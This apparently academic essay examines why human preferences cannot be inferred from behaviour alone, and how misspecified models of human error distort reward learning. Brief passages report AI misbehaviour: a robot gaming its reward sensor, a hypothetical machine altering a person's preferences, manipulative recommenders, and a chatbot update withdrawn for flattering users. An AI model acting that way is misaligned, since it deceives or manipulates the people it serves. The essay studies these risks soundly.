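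Equal odds are an unrealistic starting point, since hardly anyone thinks a contrary planner is as likely as a rational one. With more realistic odds, the observer's conclusion still comes from his starting assumption. Suppose he is 90% sure that she is rational, thinks she is otherwise contrary, and has no idea what she likes. After seeing her choose salad and then cake, he will be 90% sure that she wanted salad and then cake, but only because he was already 90% sure that she was rational.

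A weaker assumption can still help. If he assumes only that she would never get both days wrong, whatever her preferences, 81 planners remain possible. Her behaviour then rules out the ranking "cake, salad" and leaves the other three equally likely, with 27 planners each. But her choices over the two days do not show him that the assumption is true. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption of this kind *normative*.

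### What the ignorance can cost

A machine that has to act for the woman might aim only to limit its *regret*, the value it loses by following one policy when another would have served her true reward function better. Suppose it will choose her meals on the same two days, and each meal is worth 1 to her if it is the one she prefers and 0 otherwise. If the machine copies her choices, it loses nothing when she is rational and 2 when she is contrary. Any other fixed menu could also lose 2, because one of the four rankings makes it wrong on both days.

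Tossing a coin each day gives an average regret of 1, whatever she prefers, and no policy can guarantee less. If a policy earns G on average under one ranking, its regret is 2 − G. Under the opposite ranking it earns 2 − G, so its regret is G. The two regrets add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved the general version, which Armstrong and Mindermann adopt. Suppose a task lasts T steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and that under some reward function the best policy earns M, the worst earns m and the machine's policy earns G. The machine's regret is M − G. If the reward function is reversed by subtracting every reward from 1, the machine earns T − G, the best policy earns T − m, and the regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the most any policy could lose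 under either function. So whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function it cannot rule out.

Everitt and colleagues studied machines that receive their rewards through a faulty channel. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. If any fault is possible, the robot cannot conclude that it should get out of the shower and bake cakes, since the reward for baking might be the faulty one. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly treat a person's behaviour as a corrupted signal of what she wants. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer objected that this part of their work was hardly new, and urged them to put less weight on it and more on their results about simplicity.

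The bound depends on opposite reward functions remaining possible. If the observer assumes that the woman never gets both days wrong, a machine that copies her risks losing 1 instead of 2. It cannot guarantee a smaller loss, because "salad on both days" and "cake on both days" still fit what she did. Alexander Turner proves a related result in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In his simplest case, a machine moves between two states without knowing which has the reward, and it can do no better than alternate between them and collect half of it.

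If evidence has ruled out some reward functions, a machine can still allow for those that remain. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the remaining ambiguity could reduce performance in a particular task, and choose the option that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the evidence. When every reward function fits, the same method would have the machine choose the woman's lunch at random.

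A more capable machine might go beyond guessing a person's preferences and override them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can either leave a person alone or alter her so that she pursues a goal of its choosing. It assigns a 99% probability to the alteration overriding her real preferences, and 1% to whatever she pursues afterwards being what she really wants. Suppose that, left alone, she achieves 20 out of 100 by her real preferences. If the machine gives her a very easy goal, she might achieve 100 by the new preferences and 19.5 by the old ones. The machine's expected score is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 19.5 = 20.3, so it alters her. If she was not fully rational to begin with, the machine can raise its score without relying on the 1% chance, by making her pursue her original goals perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism has no term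 for mental integrity or self-determination.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a milder case, in which a system recommends one video a day and is designed to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video had five features that appealed to preferences, such as genre, and five that exploited weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. A system with full information about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos. On a scale where a perfectly matched video is worth 10 and doing something else is worth 0, its recommendations were worth −2.4 to users. A system that recommended what users would most enjoy got only 46% of its videos finished, but its recommendations were worth about 3. Gorman and Armstrong had decided in advance which features exploited weaknesses, a distinction that a system could not have inferred from viewing behaviour alone.

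### Why simplicity does not help

Results like Theorem 1 are known as *no free lunch theorems*, and most of them cause few problems in practice. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that although no learning method can do well on every conceivable problem, neural networks usually learn anyway because they tend towards simple explanations and real data tend to have simple patterns. Most of the 256 pairs that fit the woman's meals are bizarre, so an observer might likewise hope to find a sensible one by preferring simple explanations.

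The standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A record of a million meals alternating between salad and cake has low complexity, because a program of a line or two can print it. If the woman had tossed a coin to choose each meal, the shortest program would almost certainly be about as long as the record. An observer can use this measure to set starting beliefs by halving an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its shortest program.

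Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd decompositions are very simple. They call these pairs degenerate.

| Degenerate pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows her policy, whatever the reward function |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever her policy does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever her policy does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

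Under the indifferent pair, the dieter acts as she does without wanting anything. Under the greedy pair, whose reward function Cao and colleagues also describe, she wants everything she does, even her lapses and her misreading of labels. Under the anti-greedy pair, she wants the opposite of everything she does.

Their Proposition 7 shows that these pairs are simple, and its proof has two steps. First, running the planner on the reward function turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy. Second, a few more lines turn a program for the policy into a program for each degenerate pair. Suppose the two steps together add at most 100 bits. If the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits, then each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100.

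Proposition 8 concerns the sensible pair, which people would recognise as a fair account of the woman's values and failings. A second pair can be made from it by reversing the sign of every reward and replacing her planner with one that reverses the signs back before doing what the old planner did. The new pair produces the same behaviour but implies that she wants the opposite of everything she seemed to want. Its complexity is almost the same, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

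Their poker example shows that an explanation with reversed preferences need not look absurd. Alice holds a full house that only one hand could beat, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have judged from the cards that she probably would. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have judged from his manner that she would probably lose. The two explanations give her opposite reward functions, but they also give her different ways of estimating his hand, so both lead her to call.

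Pairs with "almost the same complexity" can still differ greatly in probability. An observer who halves the probability for every extra bit would think an explanation 10 bits shorter about a thousand times more likely. The proposition limits the gap between the sensible pair and its reverse but doesn't establish which is shorter, and if the answer depended on a couple of minus signs, it would reflect the programming language more than the woman. The 100 bits in the example above are a bigger problem, since a lead of that size would be overwhelming. The same NeurIPS reviewer complained that the draft gave no upper limit on this constant, and that being among the simplest pairs means little if the constant is large, because the number of qualifying pairs grows exponentially with it.

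Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. An observer might penalise slow programs as well as long ones, which would seem to count against the greedy planner, because it has to compute the woman's policy three times to score three actions. The indifferent pair avoids this penalty, since its planner never uses the reward function and runs as fast as the policy. The other two pairs avoid it if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. The planner can then detect that this program does little more than run the policy, and run the policy only once.

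Penalising only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is the simplest possible, while penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. An observer could require the planner and reward function to be equally complicated, but a pair that is indifferent on some days and greedy on the others might also meet that requirement. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* in a series on value learning, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought it suggested, but did not establish, that the penalties machine learning researchers use in practice would also fail.

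### Whether the sensible explanation is more complex

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. It doesn't establish how complex the sensible pair is, so that pair might be the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann believe the sensible pair is well above the minimum, but they offer this as a conjecture (Conjecture 9) and support it with informal arguments.

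They point out that a sensible account of someone's mistakes has to include a lot of detail. Besides saying that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, it has to give the size of the effect for this person and this product, and explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs the woman never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair every action is a mistake of the same size.

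People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Any sensible decomposition therefore contains information about the person who judged it sensible, in addition to the information in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

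None of this quite establishes the conclusion, because a long explanation can still be the shortest one available. If the woman's brain stores something like a reward function and pursues it imperfectly, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain the sensible pair. The degenerate pairs, which are built from her behaviour, would then be slightly longer.

A defender of the conjecture can argue that the shortest program that outputs both her behaviour and a list of her mistakes must be longer than the shortest program that outputs her behaviour alone, unless a short program could derive the mistakes from the behaviour. Nobody has found a short program that derives her mistakes this way, which is some evidence that none exists, though nobody has found a short program for her behaviour either.

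The draft that the NeurIPS reviewers read had a formal proof instead of the conjecture. It assumed that the woman's mistakes remain complex even when her policy is known, and the reviewer who questioned the constant called this a strong assumption that the draft did not justify. The reviewer found the explanation given in reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values are not irreducibly complex, because many of them serve other values. Someone may want a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu, for example, so a machine that knew a few of her values could work out many more. If this is right, the sensible reward function may be shorter than Armstrong and Mindermann suppose. But the method infers one value from another by assuming that people choose means that suit their ends. This is an assumption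 about the planner, and an observer could not infer it from behaviour alone.

### Choosing a better language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Switching between two languages changes complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a language that writes the sensible pair as the single symbol 0 and gives every other pair an extremely long name, so that choosing the simplest pair in that language would give the right answer.

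They exclude such languages by calling a language *reasonable* only if it can briefly express a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward function, picking the action with the highest reward, and reversing two signs. Each takes a few lines in ordinary programming languages. A reasonable language may still give the sensible pair a very short name, but the names of the degenerate pairs can be longer only by the length of the operations that turn the sensible pair into them. Someone who designs a language so that the sensible pair has the shortest name has already decided what the woman values.

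### Physics and Hume

Every theory goes beyond its evidence, but this result has practical consequences, because two accounts of a person's preferences can agree on everything she will do while a machine that acts on one may do the opposite of a machine that acts on the other. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could favour either theory, but this hardly matters, since an engineer could use either and get the same satellite orbits.

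In an example from a comment below the post, one machine concludes that a man doesn't really want coffee and drinks it only because he can't wake up without it. Another concludes that people really want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it. Each conclusion can fit the same behaviour perfectly, given a suitable planner.

The contrast with physics is less sharp than Armstrong suggests. Physicists also divide the world into two parts, laws and starting conditions, and absurd divisions fit the facts there too. One has an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. It predicts history perfectly but is useless for working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. However, physicists can often arrange the different action, watch the result, and reject a law that gives the wrong answer. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the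 observer already knows the result of every such experiment on the woman.

Armstrong and Mindermann present the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the same argument to every method that trains AI systems on records of human choices. A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or a wish to fit in, or may be trying to influence what the system does later. *The Specification Trap* also rejects the reply that a designer can assume people have utility functions and then estimate them, because that assumption is itself a normative commitment.

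The theorem can be understood as a limit on what behaviour reveals, as well as an instance of Hume's gap. If what the dieter wants is a fact about her mind, her behaviour is not enough to establish it, but other kinds of evidence might be. If calling her purchase a mistake is partly a judgment about how she ought to live, no evidence about her mind would be enough. The mathematics is the same in both cases. It also gives a reason, which Hume did not, to think that a preference for simple explanations would fail to close the gap.

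### Why people agree about each other

People constantly infer each other's wishes and are often right. If a man takes out a knife and makes a sandwich, observers assume he wanted a sandwich, not that he tried to stab himself and failed. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one participant used such an example to argue that a few obvious constraints would be enough. The example counts against the anti-greedy and indifferent accounts, and many similar cases would rule out many more.

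Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd account is easy to reject. But he thought that there are vast numbers of them, many simpler than the sensible one, and that someone who kept adding constraints until only the sensible account remained would have written it by hand. Another participant asked about the constraint that people do better than chance at getting what they want. If people are unknowingly steering towards a disaster that random behaviour would have avoided, a machine that relied on this constraint would infer that they want the disaster.

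A more systematic version of the idea accepts a reward function as someone's goal only if any program that scores as well on it as they do must be much longer than the reward function. Winning at chess passes this test for a strong player, because the rules for winning are short and programs that play as well are long. The degenerate pairs fail, because the woman's policy is only about as long as her greedy reward function, and a program that does nothing can match her score on a reward function of all zeros. Reversed preferences usually fail too, because she scores so badly on them that a short program could do better. This test uses simplicity more precisely than the approach Armstrong and Mindermann rule out, but it assumes that people are good at getting what they want, so it would give the wrong answer about Steinhardt and Evans's smoker if he really wants to quit.

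In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong argues that people reach similar conclusions about each other because evolution gave them similar assumptions for interpreting behaviour. The person they are discussing often agrees with them. Armstrong thinks programmers can usually rely on these assumptions, provided they notice that they are doing so.

His example is a company that wants to remove clickbait from its feeds. Its programmers label examples, train a neural network on them and correct its errors, just as they would to recognise photographs of dogs. But clickbait is roughly content that people are likely to click on and would not, on reflection, want to see, so every label is a judgment about someone else's preferences. When the programmers think they are fixing a bug, they may be adding another such judgment, and the filter may fail on new material or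 for users who don't share their view.

### Asking her

Asking the woman whether she wanted the cake does not solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour and therefore part of her policy. Suppose that on Wednesday she either says that she wishes she had eaten salad on both days or says nothing. She now has eight possible policies, and there are 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 planners. Whatever she does and says, exactly 512 of them fit under each of the four rankings. If the observer began with equal odds, he still gives every ranking a probability of 25%.

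A person's expression of regret becomes evidence about her preferences once an observer assumes that people usually mean what they say about their regrets. Armstrong's 2017 post *Normative assumptions* shows that the observer can apply this assumption in two equivalent ways. He can revise his beliefs more than he otherwise would whenever he hears someone express regret, or he can start out believing that planners which produce sincere regret are more common. A companion post extends the idea to other things people say about themselves. Most people would accept the assumption in most conversations but make exceptions for politeness, embarrassment and self-deception, and each exception is a further judgment that the person's words cannot confirm.

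The theorem covers only what the woman does and says. Armstrong's later post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes knowledge of an agent's behaviour from knowledge of its inner workings, which might help distinguish Alice's wish for money from her wish for Bob. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, lists reading a system's values from its physical or computational structure among the field's unsolved philosophical problems.

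Such an inspection may also fail because the person has no reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the idea that people approximately maximise one, on the grounds that some values cannot be measured on a common scale and that people construct many preferences only when they need them. If Lichtenstein and Slovic's student had no settled ranking of his two bets, an observer could still write down pairs of planners and reward functions that reproduce all his answers, but no pair would be the true one.

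## What a wrong model of human error does to the inference

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers an observer who assumes nothing about how people make mistakes. In practice, observers always assume some model of those mistakes, usually the softmax formula, and they know it isn't quite right. How much they can learn therefore depends on how badly a slightly wrong model distorts their conclusions.

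### Errors the inference can absorb

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who has unlimited data but assumes the wrong planner for the person he observes. He looks for rewards that would produce her behaviour if she used the planner he assumes. His mistake is harmless if the rewards he finds have the same best policies as her true rewards. A stricter standard also requires both sets of rewards to rank all the other policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy isn't available.

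An observer who assumes that a person is perfectly rational has no guarantee of finding her best policies if she uses any other planner. If he assumes softmax instead, he will still find them as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best action more often than any other. This condition can hold whether she picks the best of three options 40% of the time or 99% of the time, but it fails for a naive hyperbolic discounter who usually ends up at the doughnut shop.

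By the stricter standard, an observer who assumes softmax can safely be wrong only about the noise scale. Suppose yoghurt is worth 0 to a woman, fruit 1.2 and cake 2, and she chooses them 10%, 15% and 75% of the time. An observer using softmax with a noise scale of 1 infers that fruit is worth ln(15 ÷ 10) = 0.41 more than yoghurt, and cake ln(75 ÷ 10) = 2.01 more. He ranks the three correctly. But if he has to choose for her between fruit and a lucky dip with equal chances of cake and yoghurt, he will pick the lucky dip, because he values it at about 1 and the fruit at only 0.41. By her own values, the lucky dip is worth 1 and the fruit 1.2.

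These results are for the version of softmax in which the person plans as though she will make no more mistakes. The maximum entropy model is less robust than this version but more robust than perfect rationality. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate found the result for discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

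### When a small error is enough

An observer might settle for rewards that are nearly right instead of requiring a guarantee of exactly the right ranking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong the rewards could be, using a distance that ignores potential shaping and changes of scale. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. If the observer is wrong by any amount about the discount factor or about where actions lead, he has no guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5, which is a very large error.

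The woman who can be at home or at the shop shows how this happens. Her reward is −1 for moving and 0 for staying put. Suppose her discount factor is 0.899 but the observer assumes 0.9. Some reward functions that fit her behaviour under that assumption give the shop a potential of 1,000. They give her 899 for moving to the shop and −100 for every period she then stays there. At a discount factor of 0.9, those penalties have a present value of −900, so the trip is worth −1, which is correct. At 0.899, their present value is only about −890, so the trip seems to be worth about 9. A machine that planned with these rewards and her true discount factor would move her to the shop.

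Hardly anyone would believe in rewards hundreds of times larger than the cost of the trip. The theorem shows only that the method doesn't rule them out, not how often an inference would produce them. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might restore some guarantees, provided that the true one is still among them.

Small errors in the record of someone's behaviour cause similar trouble. If a woman prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 and the noise scale is 1, she chooses tea 50.25% of the time. An observer who estimates 49.75% will infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that for softmax, and for any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, such errors can almost completely reverse the inferred preferences, however tightly the errors are limited. Their distance may exaggerate the harm when someone barely prefers tea, since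 she loses almost nothing by drinking coffee. But a very erratic person could care a great deal about tea and still choose it only about half the time, so the same small error could lead to a much greater loss.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result of their own. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, they construct a hypothetical person who matches the assumed model almost exactly but still misleads the observer. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer wants to know whether she likes high or low numbers. She follows softmax, except that if she likes low numbers, she greatly overrates a narrow range just below 1. The range can be so narrow that it hardly changes her overall behaviour. But if the only choice the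 observer sees falls inside it, he will conclude that she likes high numbers.

Such a person is unlikely to exist, because her quirk has to fall on exactly the actions the observer happened to record. Hong and colleagues prove that under a condition that rules her out,

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model.

The model error measures how badly the assumed probabilities predict her choices, averaged over the situations she gets into. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the rewards. If c is 4 and the model error is 0.1, the reward error is at most 0.05, and halving the model error halves that limit.

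The condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. This can fail in simple cases, although it sounds natural because someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up from the centre is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

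They also show that the error in the model is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, but this second limit is loose. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 when the true value is 0.89 gives a limit of about 3.6, and assuming 0.99 when the true value is 0.98 gives 200. Both limits are well above 0.69, the largest model error an observer could have if he assumed that she tosses a coin every time.

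The experiments went better than these limits would suggest. In small grid worlds with simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping or were short-sighted, the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the error in the model of these people. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tried to infer the position of the landing pad from the program's behaviour. As they made their model of the players more accurate, their estimate steadily improved.

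Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, the value of a goal or the position of a pad. The theorem also assumes that a single reward function fits the behaviour best, which Skalse and Abate point out is usually false. This explains much of the difference between the two results. Someone who already knows that the pilot wants to land on a pad needs only a rough model of her errors. To infer a person's values in the same way, an observer would first have to decide nearly everything she might care about.

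### Irrational behaviour can be more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrational behaviour often reveals more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour does. They simulated people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time, so that some overestimated their control over events, some were optimistic or loss-averse, and some looked only a few steps ahead. They did not use human subjects because they would have had no way to check the inferred rewards. To learn a real subject's rewards, they would first have needed a correct theory of how her actions or her answers relate to those rewards.

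In 20 randomly generated worlds, an observer who knew a person's bias and its strength tried to work out which of 64 reward functions she had. For every bias except loss aversion, he did this better when she had the bias at some suitable strength than when she was perfectly rational.

A driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge between two cars, and an observer tries to infer which of four possible reward functions she has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so watching her leaves the observer as unsure as if they were equally likely. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed and merges if she doesn't, so watching her leaves the observer about as unsure as if only two possibilities remained. Planning less far ahead makes her a worse driver, but it also makes her behaviour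 depend more on what she wants.

The benefit depends on knowing about the bias. When Chan and colleagues interpreted the same behaviour as softmax, the observer could do worse than if he had ignored it. In one grid world, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. Under softmax, she would do this only if the nearby reward were nearly as good, so the observer overrates it. If watching her lowers the probability he gives the true reward function from 25% to 5%, it has left him worse informed.

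A roughly correct model was often good enough. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed softmax. This held even when the observer confused two forms of short-sightedness, having a low discount factor and planning only a fixed number of steps ahead. These results are a reason to study how people go wrong, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer can't learn the kind of bias from behaviour alone.

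### Unnoticed options and habits

An observer can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger packet that looks dull. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Samuelson's method can make the same mistake, because it treats every bundle the shopper could have afforded but didn't buy as one she turned down.

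Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated people who crossed grids containing patches of lava. They varied the list of routes the person could choose from and the list the robot thought she had, then measured how much reward the robot lost through its mistake. The median loss was zero, so the mistake often made no difference. The average loss was also zero when both lists included the best route and one list contained all of the other. If the robot lost reward in one case because its list left out some routes, it gained the same amount when the two lists were swapped.

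The results were much worse when the person didn't have the best route and each list contained routes missing from the other. The average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7, compared with an average of 0.23 when the robot's list included all of the person's routes. Suppose she knows only two routes, both long and covered in lava, and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's list omits her worse route but includes several shorter, safer ones she doesn't know, her choice looks like the worst available. The robot will infer that she likes long walks and lava, when she actually dislikes both.

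Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a list that is too long for the robot, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. That is sensible when the person has several options, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, because the shopper had noticed only one packet and the robot's list was already longer than hers.

Softmax also assumes that each choice contains a fresh random error, whereas people tend to repeat their choices. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by route A four days running although route B is shorter. If the observer knows her rewards, softmax still gives B the highest probability on the fifth day, because it treats the earlier walks as unrelated errors. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of separate actions. Their model makes better policies more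 likely but assumes that each person keeps to one policy, so four walks along A make a fifth very probable.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. It predicted real players' behaviour far more accurately than softmax. Over games lasting less than three minutes, it did about as well as a program trained on much more human data. They told the model what the players were trying to achieve, so the experiment tested how well it predicted behaviour. They hope the model will also improve the inference of rewards.

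A wrong model of human error would change how much an observer infers from repeated behaviour. Suppose he thinks a woman is equally likely to value route A 1 unit more or 1 unit less than route B, and the noise scale of her choices is 1. If she chooses afresh before every walk, four walks along A should make him 98% confident that she prefers it. If she chose once, with the same chance of error, and has followed that route ever since, the four walks count as one piece of evidence and he should be only 73% confident. A machine that treats each repetition of a routine as a separate choice could therefore become almost certain of a preference from one decision made years ago.

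### One score for many people

Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons usually fit a single score to each answer with the Bradley–Terry formula, as if one person had made all the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the choices depend on factors missing from the data, which they call *hidden context*. These may be who is answering, the standard she was told to apply, or a bias that affects her only on some days.

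In the paper's main example, a company asks students to rate an assistant that helps with university applications. Most of the students come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which the American government gives to low-income students. Suppose 80% prefer an answer that leaves the grants out, by 1 unit each, and 20% prefer one that mentions them, by 10 units each. Mentioning the grants is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving them out, so the formula puts that answer ahead by ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39. The assistant learns to say less about the grants, which slightly pleases most students but may leave others unable to afford a degree.

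Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the scores rank answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives. This rule can rank an answer first even when most people prefer a different one. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B's Borda count is 70% and A's is 60%, so B ranks first although 60% of people prefer A to B.

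| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. If the developers had never included C, A would have won. The majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to rank the answers A, C, B, which would lower B's average to 40%.

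The theorem also applies to one person whose answers depend on the wording of the question. If she prefers one treatment when she reads about lives saved and another when she reads about deaths, the score combines the two answers according to how often each wording appeared, so it depends on the mix of questions as well as on her.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a program to give each answer a range of scores. They tried it on data in which some raters had judged a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the program which was which. The range was wide where the two standards conflicted. Lowering the scores of answers with a wide range also made the program much less likely to favour harmful answers that users had tricked a chatbot into giving. A wide range indicates that some information is missing, but developers still have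 to find out whether people wanted different things or some made mistakes.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that this had weakened another signal that was keeping the flattery in check. Some users may have enjoyed the flattery and others may have mistaken it for good advice, but a thumbs-up did not distinguish between the two.

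### Clicks as preferences

Social media companies use revealed preference on a very large scale. They record what people click on, reply to and keep watching, and show them more of whatever holds their attention. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to make its users better off but can observe only how they use it. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they do in the moment may differ from what they want.

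The model reproduces two familiar patterns. People can have long sessions that they get little out of, and a platform can make a series of changes that each increase use until its users suddenly quit. Suppose each of the first five videos in a session adds 1 to a user's welfare, and every later one takes away 0.5 because she loses sleep. She can't easily stop once she has started, but she can decide to delete the app. At five videos a session she gains 5. If the company makes it harder to stop and she watches ten, she gains 2.5, and at fifteen she gains nothing. At twenty she would lose 2.5, so she deletes the app. The company had recorded every earlier change as an improvement because she was watching more.

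Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the company had found better videos, she might also have watched fifteen and gained more from each. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the content changes, and the company can't tell that from the length of her sessions alone.

Milli and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's engagement ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with funding from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. They asked users about the posts the ranking selected for them and the posts they would have seen in chronological order, and compared the two. The ranking showed users more emotional posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said that these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents,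 and they did not prefer the political posts that the ranking had selected.

The audit shows that clicks and stated preferences can disagree, but it alone can't establish that the stated preferences are right, because people may give researchers the answers they think reflect well on them. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by stated preferences, angry and hostile posts became less common, but the new ranking may have made people more likely to see only views they already shared.

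### When the system changes the behaviour it learns from

Unlike the learners discussed so far, a recommendation system influences the behaviour it learns from. Suppose a woman buys cake on 27% of evenings, and a shopping app finds that showing her a certain advert when she is tired raises this to 73%. If the app models her choices using softmax with a noise scale of 1 and ignores its own influence, its estimate of cake's value to her, relative to walking past, will rise from −1 to 1. The new estimate favours showing the advert again, and her purchases will keep confirming that estimate.

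An obvious improvement is to record when the system has intervened. In their appendix on machines that alter people, Armstrong and Mindermann add a switch to the description of every situation, which is on if the system has interfered with the person and off otherwise. Suppose she never buys cake when the switch is off and always buys it when the switch is on. This rules out the theory that she is rational and her wishes never change, since she would then behave the same way in both cases. But, as with Armstrong's button-pressing agent, it leaves open whether the advert changed what she wants or only what she does.

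Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides someone's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret. This criterion distinguishes a helpful advert from a manipulative one. If walking past is worth 1 to the woman and cake is worth 0, an advert that raises her purchases from 27% to 73% of evenings increases her average loss from 0.27 to 0.73. A notice about the sugar in the cake might reduce it. But the calculation depends on the reward function we assume she has. If she really prefers cake, the advert is helpful and the notice is manipulative.

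The definition also has no natural baseline, so it doesn't distinguish between causing someone's mistake and failing to correct it, though most people would see a large difference. If a reminder would have reduced her purchases to 5% of evenings, a system that leaves her alone at 27% has put her in a situation with avoidable regret, so it too counts as overriding her preferences.

A company can measure how much an advert changes behaviour by showing it to a random group of users and not to the rest. It can't tell from the result whether the advert informed the users who saw it or manipulated them.

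## Whether welfare economics had already met the problem

Economists had been arguing since the 1970s about whether people's choices reveal what is good for them. By 2008 some had proved that choices alone cannot reveal this, even for a person who never makes a mistake. They had also noticed that allowing for mistakes makes the problem worse.

### Acting on preferences one does not have

*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* notes that revealed preference theory tests whether choices are consistent, regardless of motive. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) objected that people often choose for reasons other than their own advantage, such as moral rules.

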